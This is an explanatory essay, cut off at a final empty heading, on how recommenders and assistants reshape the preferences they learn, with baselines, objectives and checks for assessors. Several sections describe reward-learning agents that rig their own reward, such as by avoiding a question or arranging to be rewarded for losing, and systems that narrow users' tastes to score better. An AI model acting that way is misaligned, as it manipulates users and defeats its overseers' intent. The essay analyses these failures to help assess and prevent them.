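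So a stable model isn't necessarily the best predictor, and even the best one may not be good for anyone but the developer. The definitions of stable and optimal models refer only to the loss, which here measures prediction error. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the two models lie close together when influence is weak. In the bicycle example, weak influence also keeps both close to the uninfluenced model, which is somewhat reassuring.

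The theory also assumes that deploying the same model always produces the same data, whatever came before. This is a large assumption, because people have memories. In the two-rate example without an outside pull, Maya's response to the app depends on what it has already shown her, and there is no single stable point. Any value would be stable once she had reached it. If the app had started at m = 0.5, for example, both numbers would have settled at 0.125.

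### How much a small independent signal helps

Hardt (2026) reports a more hopeful result in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*. He assumes that some part of the outcome, s, doesn't depend on the model, such as the effect of a video's quality on how long people watch it. In this example, the platform also displays a video more prominently when it predicts a longer watch time, which adds k times the prediction to the actual watch time. If k is between 0 and 1, retraining converges to s/(1 − k). With k = 0.5, a video that people would watch for 10 minutes on its merits ends up with a prediction of 20 minutes, and people do watch it for 20 minutes.

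If k is the same for every video, the relative predictions are still right, since a video with twice the merit gets twice the prediction. Hardt proves that retraining recovers this relative pattern however strong the feedback is, as long as the developer adds a large enough penalty on large predictions. This counts against the fear that feedback always hides what people want.

The result is weaker when feedback is uneven, as Hardt shows. Suppose Maya would watch a cookery video for 10 minutes on its merits and a cycling video for 6, but k is 0.5 for cookery and 0.8 for cycling. Retraining settles on 20 minutes for cookery and 30 for cycling. The app now wrongly ranks cycling above cookery, and all its data support that ranking. Uneven feedback seems likely, because people's tastes are firmer about some things than others. The two-rate example without an outside pull is the extreme case. If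 Maya's taste had time to adapt fully between retrainings, k would be 1 and s would be 0, and every prediction would confirm itself.

### When the system can gain by changing what it learns

In these examples the system affects the data, but it doesn't choose its actions for that purpose. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) consider an agent that learns its reward function while maximising it. Such an agent can gain by learning a reward function that is easier to satisfy.

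Learning is *uninfluenceable* if facts outside the agent's control determine the reward function, so the agent's actions can reveal it but not change it. Otherwise it is *influenceable*. Learning is *riggable* if the agent's choice of policy can change the reward function it will learn on average. All riggable learning is influenceable, but some influenceable learning is not riggable.

In the paper's main example, a child choosing between banking and medicine adopts whichever career the first parent they ask recommends. Reward is easier to earn in banking, which is worth 10 under the banker's reward function, than in medicine, which is worth 1 under the doctor's. If the parents are certain to agree, asking either one reveals the same answer, and the learning is uninfluenceable. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", the learning is riggable,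 because the child can choose the career by choosing whom to ask.

In an intermediate case, each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other. The child then has a 50% chance of each career whichever parent they ask, so the learning isn't riggable. It is still influenceable, because when the parents disagree, the choice of parent determines the career. Influenceable learning can also go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides which side an agent plays at chess, and the agent is supposed to try to win. Before the toss, it can arrange to be rewarded if its opponent wins. This isn't rigging, because the odds of being rewarded for a white or a black win stay even. But the agent will make the switch, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

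Now suppose that the child knows what each parent will say, and that asking the mother costs 1 point whichever career is right.

| Whom the child asks | Score by the banker's reward function | Score by the doctor's reward function | Reward function learned | Score the child gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother | 9 | 0 | Banker's | 9 |
| Father | 10 | 1 | Doctor's | 1 |

Asking the father is better by both reward functions, but the child asks the mother because doing so scores 9 rather than 1. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty, since the agent accepts an outcome that is worse by every reward function it might learn. They prove that the best policy never does this if the learning is unriggable. If the learning is riggable, there is always a way to relabel the reward functions, without changing the structure of the learning, that makes the best policy do it.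 A riggable system may therefore never do this with its actual rewards, but the way it learns doesn't rule it out.

The researchers also trained agents on a small grid version of the example, and one of them learned not to ask. Both parents would have said "doctor", but until the agent asked, its reward was an even mixture of the two reward functions. It therefore went straight for the banker's money, which was worth 4.9 under that mixture. Under the correct reward function it scored −0.1, when it could have scored 0.9. This case matters to an assessor because a recommender that learned in this way could score higher by not running a survey if the answers were likely to make its task harder.

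Maya's app is riggable in this sense, because what it shows her changes the taste it will later learn. If the app is myopic, it has no incentive to exploit this, but a quarter of its error still ends up in her taste. Removing the incentive to rig the learning therefore doesn't guarantee that retraining will correct the error.

Armstrong and colleagues concede that a learning process people can modify while it is running is almost certainly riggable. This is awkward because developers generally want users to be able to correct a system after release.

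### When the person asks for more of the same

Retraining can also fail when the system reports the person's current preferences honestly and the developer acts on them in good faith. Carroll and colleagues argue that periodic retraining may not free a person from lock-in, because the person may "re-express" the preference the system has maintained. If the system has kept Bob a conspiracy theorist, he will give conspiracy content +100 again when the developer asks him a year later, and the new reward model will match the old one.

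Carroll and colleagues also describe a system that makes a new plan at every step, using the person's current reward function. Working through Bob's case shows that this system would leave him in his natural state if he happened to drift back to it, unlike one with a fixed reward model. Relearning can thus preserve a change of mind, but something else has to cause the change first. Doing nothing for a single step would be enough to return Bob to his natural state, but as long as he is a conspiracy theorist, the system's best action is to show him more conspiracy content, which prevents his return.

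The argument shows that re-expression can happen but doesn't show that it is common. Bob has only two states of mind and no memory of having thought differently. A real person may remember thinking differently, or have a sister who remembers, and may tell the developer that the app has been bad for them.

### Checks an assessor can run

The easiest check is to refit the model on current data and see whether it changes. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe this as a simple way to certify stability. It certifies only stability, so an app would pass whether it had learned Maya's taste or created it.

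Comparing current preferences with data from before deployment is more informative. In the two-rate example, it would show that Maya's taste has gone from 0 to 0.25. But it does not separate the app's influence from changes that would have happened anyway, such as a new interest in cycling after a summer of watching races. If Maya used another recommender before this one, the earlier data may also reflect that system's influence. The comparison is also impossible for people who joined later, unless the developer measures their tastes before showing them anything personalised.

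Hardt offers a check that needs only three successive models. If the predicted watch time for a video goes from 10 minutes to 15 and then to 17.5, the second change is half the first, so k is 0.5. The independent part is then 15 − 0.5 × 10, or 10 minutes. Hardt shows that the calculation fails if the strength of feedback varies over time. Memory can also cause errors. The app's first three estimates of Maya's taste, with no outside pull, were 1, 0.7 and 0.52. The formula gives k = 0.6 and an independent part of 0.1, although her own taste was 0. It correctly predicts that retraining will settle at 0.25, but it counts influence left over from earlier rounds as independent.

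Developers should also log which policy produced each data point, what the system showed, and how likely it was to show it. An assessor can then refit the model without the data from the latest version, or with only the data from occasions when the system chose at random, and see whether the results change. Without the log, nobody can separate these data. The log can't remove the system's influence on the person, however. If the app shows Maya a random selection in week ten, the log will label her clicks as responses to a random policy, but she will still have watched nine weeks of cycling videos. The log also contains no evidence about policies that the developer never deployed.

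Holding out users comes closest to answering the question. Before people start using the app, the developer randomly assigns some of them to a version that doesn't personalise, and keeps them on it. Later the developer measures both groups with the same survey or random selection of videos, for example, and fits a separate preference model to each group. If the two models differ by more than chance would explain, the system has probably changed the preferences it is learning. In the two-rate example, held-out users like Maya would still be at 0 and the others would be at 0.25, even though the app predicts the second group perfectly.

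The idea resembles a remedy that Armstrong and colleagues propose. An agent that must maximise whatever reward is written in an envelope an hour from now can write that reward itself. If it must instead maximise what someone would have written had nobody switched the agent on, its own message is no evidence of the right answer, and the learning becomes uninfluenceable. Nobody can observe what Maya would have wanted without the app, but held-out users provide an estimate for people like her.

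That estimate has several weaknesses:

- It is an average, and opposite effects can cancel out. A recommender that pushed left-wing users left and right-wing users right, as in Evans and Kasirzadeh's simulation, might leave the average unchanged. The developer should therefore also compare the spread of preferences, and compare users with similar starting tastes.
- Held-out users talk to other users and see what has become popular through the app, so the comparison will tend to understate the effect when most people use the system. (Models of many users deal with this directly.)
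- The held-out version influences people too, as random recommendations do.
- Small effects need large groups. By the usual formula, detecting a two-point difference in a click rate of about 62% takes roughly 9,000 people in each group, with one observation per person.

The developer of a chat assistant can compare the ratings of regular users with those of people who have never used it. The two groups may have differed from the start, because people choose whether to use an assistant. Once an assistant is popular, people who have never used it also become hard to find and unusual in other ways.

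A developer who kept no holdout group at the start can still switch off personalisation for a random sample of current users and watch whether their preferences drift back. This tests directly for the outside pull, but it takes a long time. With c = 0.01, a pause of ten rounds would undo only about a tenth of the shift in Maya's taste, which an assessor could easily mistake for no movement. If her interest in cycling survived a much longer pause, that would show that it no longer depends on the app, but not whether the app instilled it.

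## Deciding which preference changes are acceptable

A holdout group can show that an app changed its users' tastes, but not whether the change is objectionable. If Maya's app gave her an interest in cycling, she may be better off. Before a developer can penalise unwanted changes, someone has to decide which changes are unwanted. The usual method is to choose a baseline, meaning an acceptable way for preferences to develop over time, and treat departures from it as suspect.

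Three cases are useful for comparing baselines:

- Leo, a pupil who dislikes maths, enjoys it after a year with a tutoring program.
- Charlie starts using his therapy chatbot while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot could help him to question them, or it could reinforce them.
- Ruth's video feed shows her slightly more extreme political videos every month. By December, she calls a video moderate that she would have called extreme in January.

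Most people would be glad for Leo, would want the chatbot to change Charlie's thinking, and would object to what happened to Ruth. A baseline that leads to different judgments isn't necessarily wrong, but anyone who defends it should explain why the judgments differ.

### Four baselines

The simplest baseline is the person's preferences at the start. By this standard, Leo's enjoyment of maths and Charlie's recovery both count as unwanted shifts. The baseline gives the expected result for Ruth, provided the developer measures the right thing. Ruth may say in both January and December that she prefers moderate videos, so asking her only this would reveal no change. The developer would have to ask her to rate the same videos both times.

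Initial preferences also go out of date for reasons unrelated to the system. Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026), in *HorizonBench*, followed 160 people through seven surveys over 13 weeks. At each survey, participants described a new experience they had planned for the next two weeks, picked six of their preferences that it might affect, and rated them on a seven-point scale. Two weeks later, they reported whether the event had happened and rated the same preferences again. The researchers counted an event as changing preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. Of the 470 events that had happened or were under way, 17.5% met this threshold (95% confidence interval 13.2% to 21.9%). The share would be 69.6% with a one-point threshold, 45.7% with two points and 6.6% with four.

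A developer can't treat these figures as a natural rate of change and subtract them from the change seen in a product's users. People rarely rate themselves identically twice, so some of the measured change is noise. Participants also picked preferences that they expected the event to affect, which probably makes the rate higher than for preferences in general. Nearly all of them were under 40, and 87% worked in data annotation or AI training. Still, the study makes it hard to defend using people's preferences in January as the right standard for what they should prefer in December.

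Assistants tend to fall back on old preferences even without being told to. Li and colleagues also tested 25 language models on simulated six-month histories in which a life event had sometimes changed what the user wanted. On average, 29.2% of the models' wrong answers about changed preferences matched the old preference, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly. In a further test of two newer models, adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised accuracy by 22 points for GPT-6 Astra and 11 points for Gemini 4 Argon. So a developer who wants an assistant to respect ordinary changes of mind should probably let users state them outright.

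A second baseline is how the person's preferences would have changed without the system. This leaves room for people to grow up and change their minds, but Leo would probably have gone on disliking maths, so his new enjoyment of it still counts as an unwanted change. Nobody knows how Charlie's thinking would have changed without the chatbot. If he would have come to question it anyway, preventing this would be unacceptable, but if he would have got worse, helping him would also depart from the baseline. For Ruth, "without the system" could mean reading a newspaper or using a rival feed that pushed her even further.

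Carroll and colleagues conclude that developers should be more cautious about influence where inaction is especially hard to define. *Constructive Alignment* points out that a no-intervention baseline is also not enough where people's existing preferences reflect harm, as with addiction or discrimination.

A third baseline, change under random recommendations, is practical because a company can measure it in an experiment. It makes some sense for Ruth, although the result depends on the catalogue. If a third of the available videos are extreme, a random feed will show her plenty of them and may make them seem normal, so some of her drift would count as acceptable. Random exercises would often be too easy or too hard for Leo and might put him off maths, so a program that left his attitude unchanged would count as having shifted it. The baseline is unsuitable for Charlie, because random replies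 to a distressed person would not be a safe standard.

The last candidate baseline is the change that would occur if a human did the AI's job. *Constructive Alignment* suggests that in education the right comparison may be with a human tutor. Good tutors often get pupils to like the subject, so Leo's new enjoyment is acceptable by this baseline. A competent therapist would help Charlie question his thinking, so a chatbot that merely soothed him would depart from the baseline.

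| Baseline | Leo comes to enjoy maths | Charlie comes to question his thinking | Ruth comes to see extreme videos as moderate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences at the start | Unwanted | Unwanted | Unwanted |
| Change without the system | Unwanted, unless he would have come to enjoy it anyway | Unwanted, unless he would have done so anyway | Unwanted, unless other influences would have moved her as far |
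| Change under random items | Unwanted | No sensible baseline | Unwanted beyond what the catalogue itself produces |
| Change under a human equivalent | Acceptable | Acceptable | Depends on which human |

The human baseline works best for Leo and Charlie because schools and professional bodies have spent a long time working out what good tutors and therapists may do to the people in their care. Nobody has reached a similar agreement about feeds. Ruth's human equivalent could be a librarian, a friend who sends her links or the editor of a partisan newspaper, and the editor might have changed her preferences as much as the feed did. Developers should probably use the human baseline if their system has an established human counterpart. Otherwise, they will have to argue for some other standard.

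### Four objectives built on these choices

Carroll and colleagues turn several such choices into objectives that a developer could in principle train a system on. As before, R(θ, t) is the score that the person in cognitive state θ would give to what happens at step t, and π_noop is the policy of doing nothing.

*Natural-shifts reward* uses the preferences the person would have had without the system:

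Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ | π_noop) · R(θ, t)

At each step, the objective averages the scores the person would give in each possible cognitive state, weighted by how likely that state would be if the system had done nothing. Suppose that, left alone, Charlie would have had a 60% chance of questioning his thinking by week 20. He would score a soothing reply at −10 if he questioned his thinking and at +5 if he didn't. In week 20, a soothing reply therefore scores 0.6 × (−10) + 0.4 × 5 = −4, which gives the chatbot a reason to stop soothing him. Under the initial-reward objective, the reply would have scored +5 every week.

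The system can't tamper with this standard, because nothing it does affects what would have happened without it. But the standard uses the preferences of someone who never experienced what the system did. Derek, for example, wants to be a poet, but without his assistant he would never become one and so would never learn to hate it. Every version of him whose preferences the objective uses still wants to be a poet, so the assistant goes on encouraging him while he is miserable.

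The paper's clickbait example fails in a similar way. People who see clickbait soon lose trust in the recommendations, but a user who has never seen any would still score it highly, so the system keeps showing it. Under this objective, the system also doesn't try to improve people beyond their natural course, which is bad for Leo. One of the researchers on the 2022 paper by Carroll, Dragan and colleagues conceded this in a comment on an essay about value change, but said the approach at least guarantees that the system's effect is "not arbitrarily bad". Derek's case suggests that this guarantee holds only in the judgement of the person he would have been.

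*Constrained real-time reward* scores each step by the person as they are, but considers only policies that leave the course of their cognitive states unchanged:

maximise Σₜ R(θₜ, t), subject to P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π) = P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π_noop)

This constraint rules out influence by definition, and it often leaves inaction as the only option. In Bob's example, the only alternative to doing nothing is to turn him into a conspiracy theorist, so the system must do nothing. Carroll and colleagues report that inaction is the only optimal policy in most of their examples. Leo's program could teach him only if the lessons left his attitude to maths as it would have been without them. The constraint can also stop a system from preventing harm. If Charlie had a 30% chance of getting worse on his own, the chatbot would have to leave that chance at 30%, because preventing the decline would also be influence.

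*Privileged reward* picks one cognitive state, θ*, as the right judge and uses it throughout:

Σₜ R(θ*, t)

For Bob, θ* would presumably be his natural state, and for Diana, the woman with the AI personal trainer, her energised state. The objective is only as good as the choice of θ*, and someone has to make that choice for each kind of influence that could arise. One ambitious version uses an idealised self. Carroll and colleagues mention Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (2004), roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, and the philosopher Roderick Firth's omniscient ideal observer (1952). Nobody can put Charlie into such a state and ask him, so a developer would have to estimate his idealised preferences from what he says and does, which the chatbot has already influenced. If θ* is Derek's present ambition, this objective too would make him a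 miserable poet.

The fourth objective, *ParetoUD*, avoids choosing among a person's selves by giving all of them a veto. The authors call a policy unambiguously desirable (UD) if every self considers it at least as good as inaction:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ in Θ

Here EU_θ(π) is the expected total score that the person in state θ gives to everything that happens under policy π. From the policies that pass, the developer picks a Pareto efficient one, meaning that no other passing policy is better for one self without being worse for another.

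Inaction always passes the test, and sometimes it is the only policy that does. Over ten steps, natural Bob scores inaction at +100. Each conspiracy video replaces a +10 with a −100, so k videos bring his total to 100 − 110k, and even one video fails the test. Inaction is therefore the only policy allowed, even though influenced Bob scores it at −1,000. Diana's example has the same numbers, so tired Diana vetoes every nudge and her trainer never does anything. According to the paper, the lack of any unambiguously good action may be a reason to reconsider building the system at all. That seems right for Bob but odd for Diana, who presumably installed the trainer because she wanted to be nudged.

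ParetoUD permits more when a person's selves agree about something. If the Leo who hates maths and the Leo who loves it would both accept a year of lessons to pass the exam, the program may teach him, even though he might come to enjoy the lessons.

A system can't remove a veto by preventing the self who holds it from coming into being, because Θ includes every state that some policy could produce. But this has an awkward consequence that the paper doesn't draw out. The objective would become more restrictive as systems got better at influencing people, even if they never used the ability. A more persuasive chatbot could produce more versions of Charlie, and it would have to satisfy all of them. If it could talk him into despising the idea of recovery, that version of Charlie would get a veto over helping him recover.

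### Limiting how far a system may move people

A less strict approach is to allow some influence and put a limit on it. *Constructive Alignment* calls this bounded influence. It takes a candidate policy π and a baseline policy π₀, and measures the distance d between the preferences that the two would be expected to produce at time t:

Δ(t) = d(E_π[θₜ], E_π₀[θₜ])

A policy is admissible only if the distances Δ(t) add up to no more than a budget B and none of them exceeds a cap δ_max.

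Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, a human tutor would raise Leo's liking for maths by 0.01 a week and the program raises it by 0.04. The gap between the two starts at zero and grows by 0.03 a week. With a cap of 0.2 and a budget of 1, the program exceeds the cap in week 7, when the gap reaches 0.21, and the budget in week 8, when the weekly gaps add up to 1.08.

The formula limits the size of the gap, although the proposal describes the cap as a limit on the speed of change. A program that raised Leo's liking by an extra 0.19 in one afternoon would stay under the cap, while the slower program exceeds it. To limit speed, a developer would have to cap how much the gap grows from one step to the next. The budget counts a lasting shift again at every step, so a gap of 0.19 that persisted would use it up in six weeks. This suits Ruth's case, where a lasting shift is worse than a passing one,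 but Leo's teachers hope for a lasting liking for maths. Since the formula compares averages, opposite shifts in different users can cancel out, as they can in a holdout test.

Any limit of this kind treats Leo and Ruth alike if their preferences move equally far. *Constructive Alignment* leaves the baseline, the distance measure and the limits open, and it combines bounded influence with four other requirements. A system could meet at least two of these by influencing the person:

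- *Inner coherence* limits conflict between a person's urges, goals and values. Alice's assistant could reduce the conflict by helping her to eat well, or by weakening her wish to be healthy until it no longer conflicted with her appetite for fast food. The proposal speaks of bringing lesser goals into line with deeper commitments, but its formula measures only disagreement.
- *Reflective endorsement* limits how dissatisfied the person would be with the whole course of events, judged by their preferences at the end. It therefore shares the weakness of final reward. In December, Ruth sees nothing to regret.

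*Epistemic integrity* is harder to get round. It requires that the expected error in the beliefs behind a person's preferences doesn't grow over time. A system can't satisfy this just by being persuasive, because the standard is outside evidence. It would catch a feed that moved Ruth with false claims, though perhaps not one that moved her by repetition alone. The authors restrict it to factual error and exclude moral disagreement, so it can't settle whether her new politics are worse than her old ones. (The remaining requirement, to preserve people's options when their preferences are uncertain, has no formula yet.)

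### Weighing earlier and later selves

Philosophers asked which of a person's selves should judge a change in preferences long before recommender systems existed. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit describes a young Russian nobleman who will inherit a large estate. He is a socialist and plans to give the land to the peasants, but he fears that his ideals will fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife can revoke, and he makes her promise not to revoke it even if he later asks her to. In middle age, he asks her to revoke it. She may well feel that the older man can't release her from a promise she made to the younger one.

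Alice similarly told her assistant to refuse her future requests for unhealthy food. If the nobleman's wife is right to hold firm, perhaps the assistant should refuse as well. But nothing in the story suggests that the wife caused her husband's change of heart, whereas Alice's assistant both keeps the promise and influences the person who may ask to be released from it. If it has spent months soothing her worries about health, it has helped cause her later request. It would be safer to entrust the promise to someone else, such as a friend who must agree before Alice can change the setting.

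Parfit doesn't conclude that the earlier self's preferences should always take priority. He also discusses a man who, when young, wanted to be a poet even if he later stopped wanting to, and who has since stopped. It is far from obvious that this man now has any reason to write poems.

Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) offers a compromise. When people face a choice that may change what they value, he proposes that they take a weighted average of the values of their past, present and future selves. If Bob's natural self gets weight w and his influenced self gets 1 − w, each step without conspiracy content is worth 10w − 100(1 − w), and each step with it is worth −100w + 100(1 − w). Leaving Bob alone is better if w is above 20/31, or about 65%.

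That is more informative than a veto, because it shows how much influenced Bob would have to count before his approval mattered. But Diana's numbers are the same as Bob's, so her threshold is the same too. A developer who wants to protect Bob and still nudge Diana has to give natural Bob a weight above 65% and tired Diana a weight below it, and nothing in the formula justifies the difference. Like real-time reward, the formula assumes that the scores of different selves are comparable.

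Pettigrew leaves much of the weighting to the person who is choosing. This makes sense for someone deciding about their own life, but a system that learns a person's preferences can also influence how that person sets the weights. Once Bob is a conspiracy theorist, he will set them from that point of view. A developer using this approach would need weights set before the system had much influence on the user, or set by someone the system doesn't influence.

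Asking people beforehand has its own problem, which L. A. Paul examines in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Some experiences teach people something they couldn't have known without having them, and also change what they care about most. Her examples include becoming a parent and becoming a vampire. Before the change, people can't know what their new life will be like for them, so they can't properly compare it with their present one. Afterwards, they may be glad of the change, but the experience itself may have made them glad.

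Few apps change people as much as having a child does. Charlie's case comes closest, because he may be unable to imagine how he would feel without his present habits of thought. People also misjudge smaller changes. Li and colleagues cite research on projection bias, the tendency to overestimate how much one's future tastes will resemble one's present ones. Charlie's signed consent on the first day and his satisfaction at the end are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that the change was acceptable.

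Paul suggests that people facing such a choice can ask whether they want to discover what the new life would be like. A therapy app could ask Charlie whether he wants to find out how he would see things after three months of challenging conversations, and give him a way to stop. His answer would mean more if the chatbot had no part in asking, since a good persuader can make almost any future sound attractive.

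### Looking at how the change happened

Perhaps Leo and Ruth differ more in how their preferences changed than in what they now prefer. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster calls this an adaptive preference. People come to want only what is available to them, without being aware of the process. He contrasts this with changes that happen because people learn more about their options or deliberately train themselves to want different things.

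Maya's app can produce something like sour grapes. It stops showing her cookery videos, and after a while she no longer misses them. One of Elster's tests is reversibility. Suppose someone who likes living in the country moves to the city and comes to prefer it. If they would prefer the country again as soon as they moved back, they had only got used to the city. A preference based on something they had learned about city life should survive the move. A developer could run a version of this test by putting cookery videos back into Maya's feed for a month.

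If her old taste returned quickly once the options were restored, that would be good evidence that the app had narrowed it. But a taste that doesn't return could reflect learning, or a change so deep that restoring the options no longer undoes it. A feed that made Ruth's new views permanent would pass this test. Leo might fail it if his enjoyment of maths faded over the summer holidays, although nothing bad had been done to him. Adaptation isn't always bad. The philosopher Donald Bruckner defended adaptive preferences in a 2009 paper, and someone who can no longer run and comes to love swimming seems to have no reason to distrust the new preference.

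Nora Ammann proposes a more direct test of the process in *Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*. She calls a change of values illegitimate when the person lacks the ability to "self-determine and course-correct" it, or when something significantly impedes that ability. She thinks recommenders fail this test because users play no meaningful part in the changes. The order of items makes it harder to change course, and some content is compelling in the moment whatever a person's values are. She worries that assistants will do the same. For example, an assistant that has to guess what its user wants for dinner could guess more accurately by narrowing the user's tastes until they always wanted a burger and fries.

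This test separates the three cases better than any of the baselines. Charlie chose therapy and can set its goals, if the chatbot lets him. Ruth didn't choose to have her sense of what is moderate shifted, and she may never have noticed. Leo's case is less clear, because children rarely choose their maths lessons. Still, he can argue with the program and drop the subject when he is older.

The essay goes too far in treating any value change driven by a firm's *performative power* as illegitimate. Performative power measures how much a firm's algorithm can change a population's behaviour. A tutoring company whose pupils all came to like maths would have plenty of it, but we couldn't tell from that power alone whether the pupils could direct or correct the change. The researcher who commented on the essay adds that even a completely benevolent firm would still have to specify which changes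 were legitimate.

A system could partly undermine this standard as well. Ruth may still have every control she had in January, including a button that resets her feed, but have no wish to press it. The test concerns her ability, though, and an assessor can check some of that without relying on her opinion. The assessor can press the reset button on a copy of her account and see whether the recommendations change, and can survey users to find out whether they know the button exists and what their feed has been showing them. These checks would expose a control that doesn't work or that nobody can find, but they wouldn't help someone the system had persuaded never to look for it.

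### Asking people how they want to change

It seems natural for the developer to ask the person whether a change is acceptable. A *meta-preference* is a preference about one's own preferences or about how they change. Leo may wish that he liked maths, and Charlie wants to need less reassurance. Ruth may be happy for her feed to change her taste in music but not her politics. In 1971, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the well-known example of an addict who craves a drug and wishes that the craving didn't move him to act. *Recognising the importance of preference change*, a 2022 paper by Ashton, Franklin and two colleagues, applied the idea of meta-preferences to AI systems.

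Meta-preferences can separate cases that otherwise look identical. Bob and Diana have the same payoffs, but Diana may want to become someone who exercises, while natural Bob certainly doesn't want to become a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't express this directly, because its reward functions score actions and situations but not the move from one cognitive state to another. They suggest that adding such scores might capture legitimacy and autonomy more clearly. (*Constructive Alignment* also uses the word "meta-preferences", but for its five requirements, which the designers impose on every user. A user's own wishes about change could conflict with them.)

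Relying on meta-preferences has an obvious weakness, because a system can change them too. In January, Ruth might say that she doesn't want her feed to affect her politics. By December, she may think that this was timid and that the videos opened her eyes. Adding preferences about meta-preferences doesn't solve the problem, because a system can also change those. Values may change more slowly than tastes, which would make them a steadier guide, but people use some of these systems for years, and their values could still change in that time.

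So the timing and method of asking matter. A developer could ask new users concrete questions before showing them anything personalised. Ruth could rate ten political videos and say whether she would mind finding them much less extreme in a year. The developer would keep her dated answers and repeat the questions later. If her ratings had changed in a way she had said she would mind, the developer could show her both sets of answers and offer her a month of unpersonalised recommendations before she decided whether to update her answers. She could still change her mind, and the feed would have less influence over her decision.

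This wouldn't help people whose meta-preferences were already the product of pressure. *Constructive Alignment* cites feminist and critical race scholarship on how unequal power shapes what people want from work, care and their own lives. A girl who has heard for years that maths isn't for girls may not want to like it, and a tutoring program that deferred to her wouldn't try to change that. Someone else then has to decide that she should be encouraged to like it. Schools make such decisions all the time, and parents and the public can challenge them. The company that runs Ruth's feed has no comparable authority over her politics, even if it believes her new views are better.

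## Predicting and penalising preference shifts before deployment

A holdout test can measure a shift in preferences only after users have gone through it. To anticipate a shift before deployment, a developer has to predict how people would change under a recommender that none of them has used. In 2022, two years before the DR-MDP paper, Carroll and colleagues proposed predicting this from past clicks. They also proposed using the predictions in training to penalise a policy when preferences move away from a baseline judged safe. The two baselines they chose were the person's initial preferences and the preferences the person would have developed with random recommendations. They call the changes that occur under random recommendations natural preference shifts.

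### From past clicks to simulated users

The method starts from logs of what each user saw and chose. At each step the recommender shows a *slate*, or set of items, and the user picks one. The logs don't contain preferences, so the developer has to assume a *choice model*, a formula for how people's preferences affect what they pick.

Carroll and colleagues represent both preferences and items as lists of numbers. If u is a person's preferences and x is an item, the value of the item to that person is u · x, the sum of the products of the matching numbers. Their choice model is

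P(x | s, u) ∝ P(s = x) · e^(β u·x)

Here P(s = x) is the share of slate s that consists of item x, and β sets how reliably people pick what they like. If two items are equally common and one is worth 1 more than the other, people pick it 2.7 times as often as the other when β is 1 and 55 times as often when β is 4.

The developer next trains a neural network on the logs. Given a user's history, the network outputs a probability distribution over what the user will prefer at the next step. The choice model combines this distribution with the next slate to predict a choice, and training adjusts the network until the predicted choices fit the ones people made. The logs don't record what users prefer, so the network is trained to output preferences that would explain the clicks if the choice model were correct.

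To test a new recommender, the developer extends each user's real history with simulated steps. At each step, the network estimates the user's preferences, the new recommender supplies a slate, and the program samples a choice from the predicted probabilities. The program then adds the slate and the choice to the history and repeats. Averaging many runs gives a forecast of the user's preferences at every future step.

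The baseline of random recommendations takes more work to estimate, because the users in the logs had already used an earlier recommender. A second network estimates each user's initial preferences from their later choices, and a third predicts how those preferences would have developed with random items. This loses some information, since a person's initial preferences are only part of the state of mind that determines how their preferences change. In the researchers' tests, these estimates of what would have happened were generally less accurate than the forecasts.

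Finally, the developer adds the penalty to the new recommender's objective and trains the recommender by reinforcement learning on the simulated users, so no real person has to use a harmful version while it is still learning.

This improves on simulations such as that of Jiang and colleagues because the network learns the rules for how preferences change, which those researchers wrote themselves. Only the choice model is still written by hand. Many recommenders already learn how tastes change over time, according to *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024), but they do so to recommend better items, and their effect on users' preferences remains unclear.

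### The shift measure and the penalty

Let uₜ be the user's preferences at step t under the new recommender, xₜ the item they pick, and vₜ the preferences they would have had under the safe baseline. The measure of the shift is

D(u, v) = Σₜ E[xₜ·uₜ − xₜ·vₜ]

where E is the average over everything that could happen. D is the value of the chosen items to the user as they now are, minus the value of the same items to the user as they would have been. If the app has given Maya a taste for cycling and now shows her cycling videos, she gets a lot from them, but the Maya of the baseline would not, so D is large.

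With u₀ for initial preferences and nₜ for natural ones, the penalised objective is

maximise Σₜ E[xₜ·uₜ] − ν₁ D(u, u₀) − ν₂ D(u, n)

The weights ν₁ and ν₂ set how much each kind of shift costs. Collecting the terms for a single step gives

(1 − ν₁ − ν₂) xₜ·uₜ + ν₁ xₜ·u₀ + ν₂ xₜ·nₜ

Dividing by the first bracket gives the version the researchers used in training, xₜ·uₜ + ν₁′ xₜ·u₀ + ν₂′ xₜ·nₜ. The recommender's reward for an item is therefore a weighted sum of how well it matches the user's present, initial and natural preferences. The experiments gave the three equal weight, which corresponds to setting both ν₁ and ν₂ to 1/3. If ν₁ and ν₂ add up to 1, present preferences stop counting, and if they add up to more than 1, the recommender is rewarded for showing people things they currently dislike.

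Implementations should follow the paper's equation, which subtracts D from the reward. The training pseudocode adds D instead, so copying it literally would reward the shifts the penalty is meant to prevent.

### One step with equal weights

Suppose Maya's preferences have two dimensions, cooking and cycling. She starts at (1, 0), and if she had been shown random videos, she would have reached (0.8, 0.6) by now. In each case below, she picks an item that exactly matches her current preferences.

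| What has happened to Maya | Present preferences and item | Value by present preferences | Value by initial preferences | Value by natural preferences | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The app has moved her to cycling | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| She has changed naturally | (0.8, 0.6) | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 2.8 |
| She has not changed | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| She has gone half as far as she naturally would | (0.95, 0.32) | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 2.9 |

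An objective that counted only engagement would give all four cases a score of 1. The penalised objective scores natural change higher than the shift towards cycling, as its designers intended. But it gives natural change and no change the same score, and it scores highest when Maya has gone only half as far as she would have by herself. With equal weights, the recommender can therefore score higher by slowing down the changes that the second baseline treats as safe.

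### What happened in the simulation

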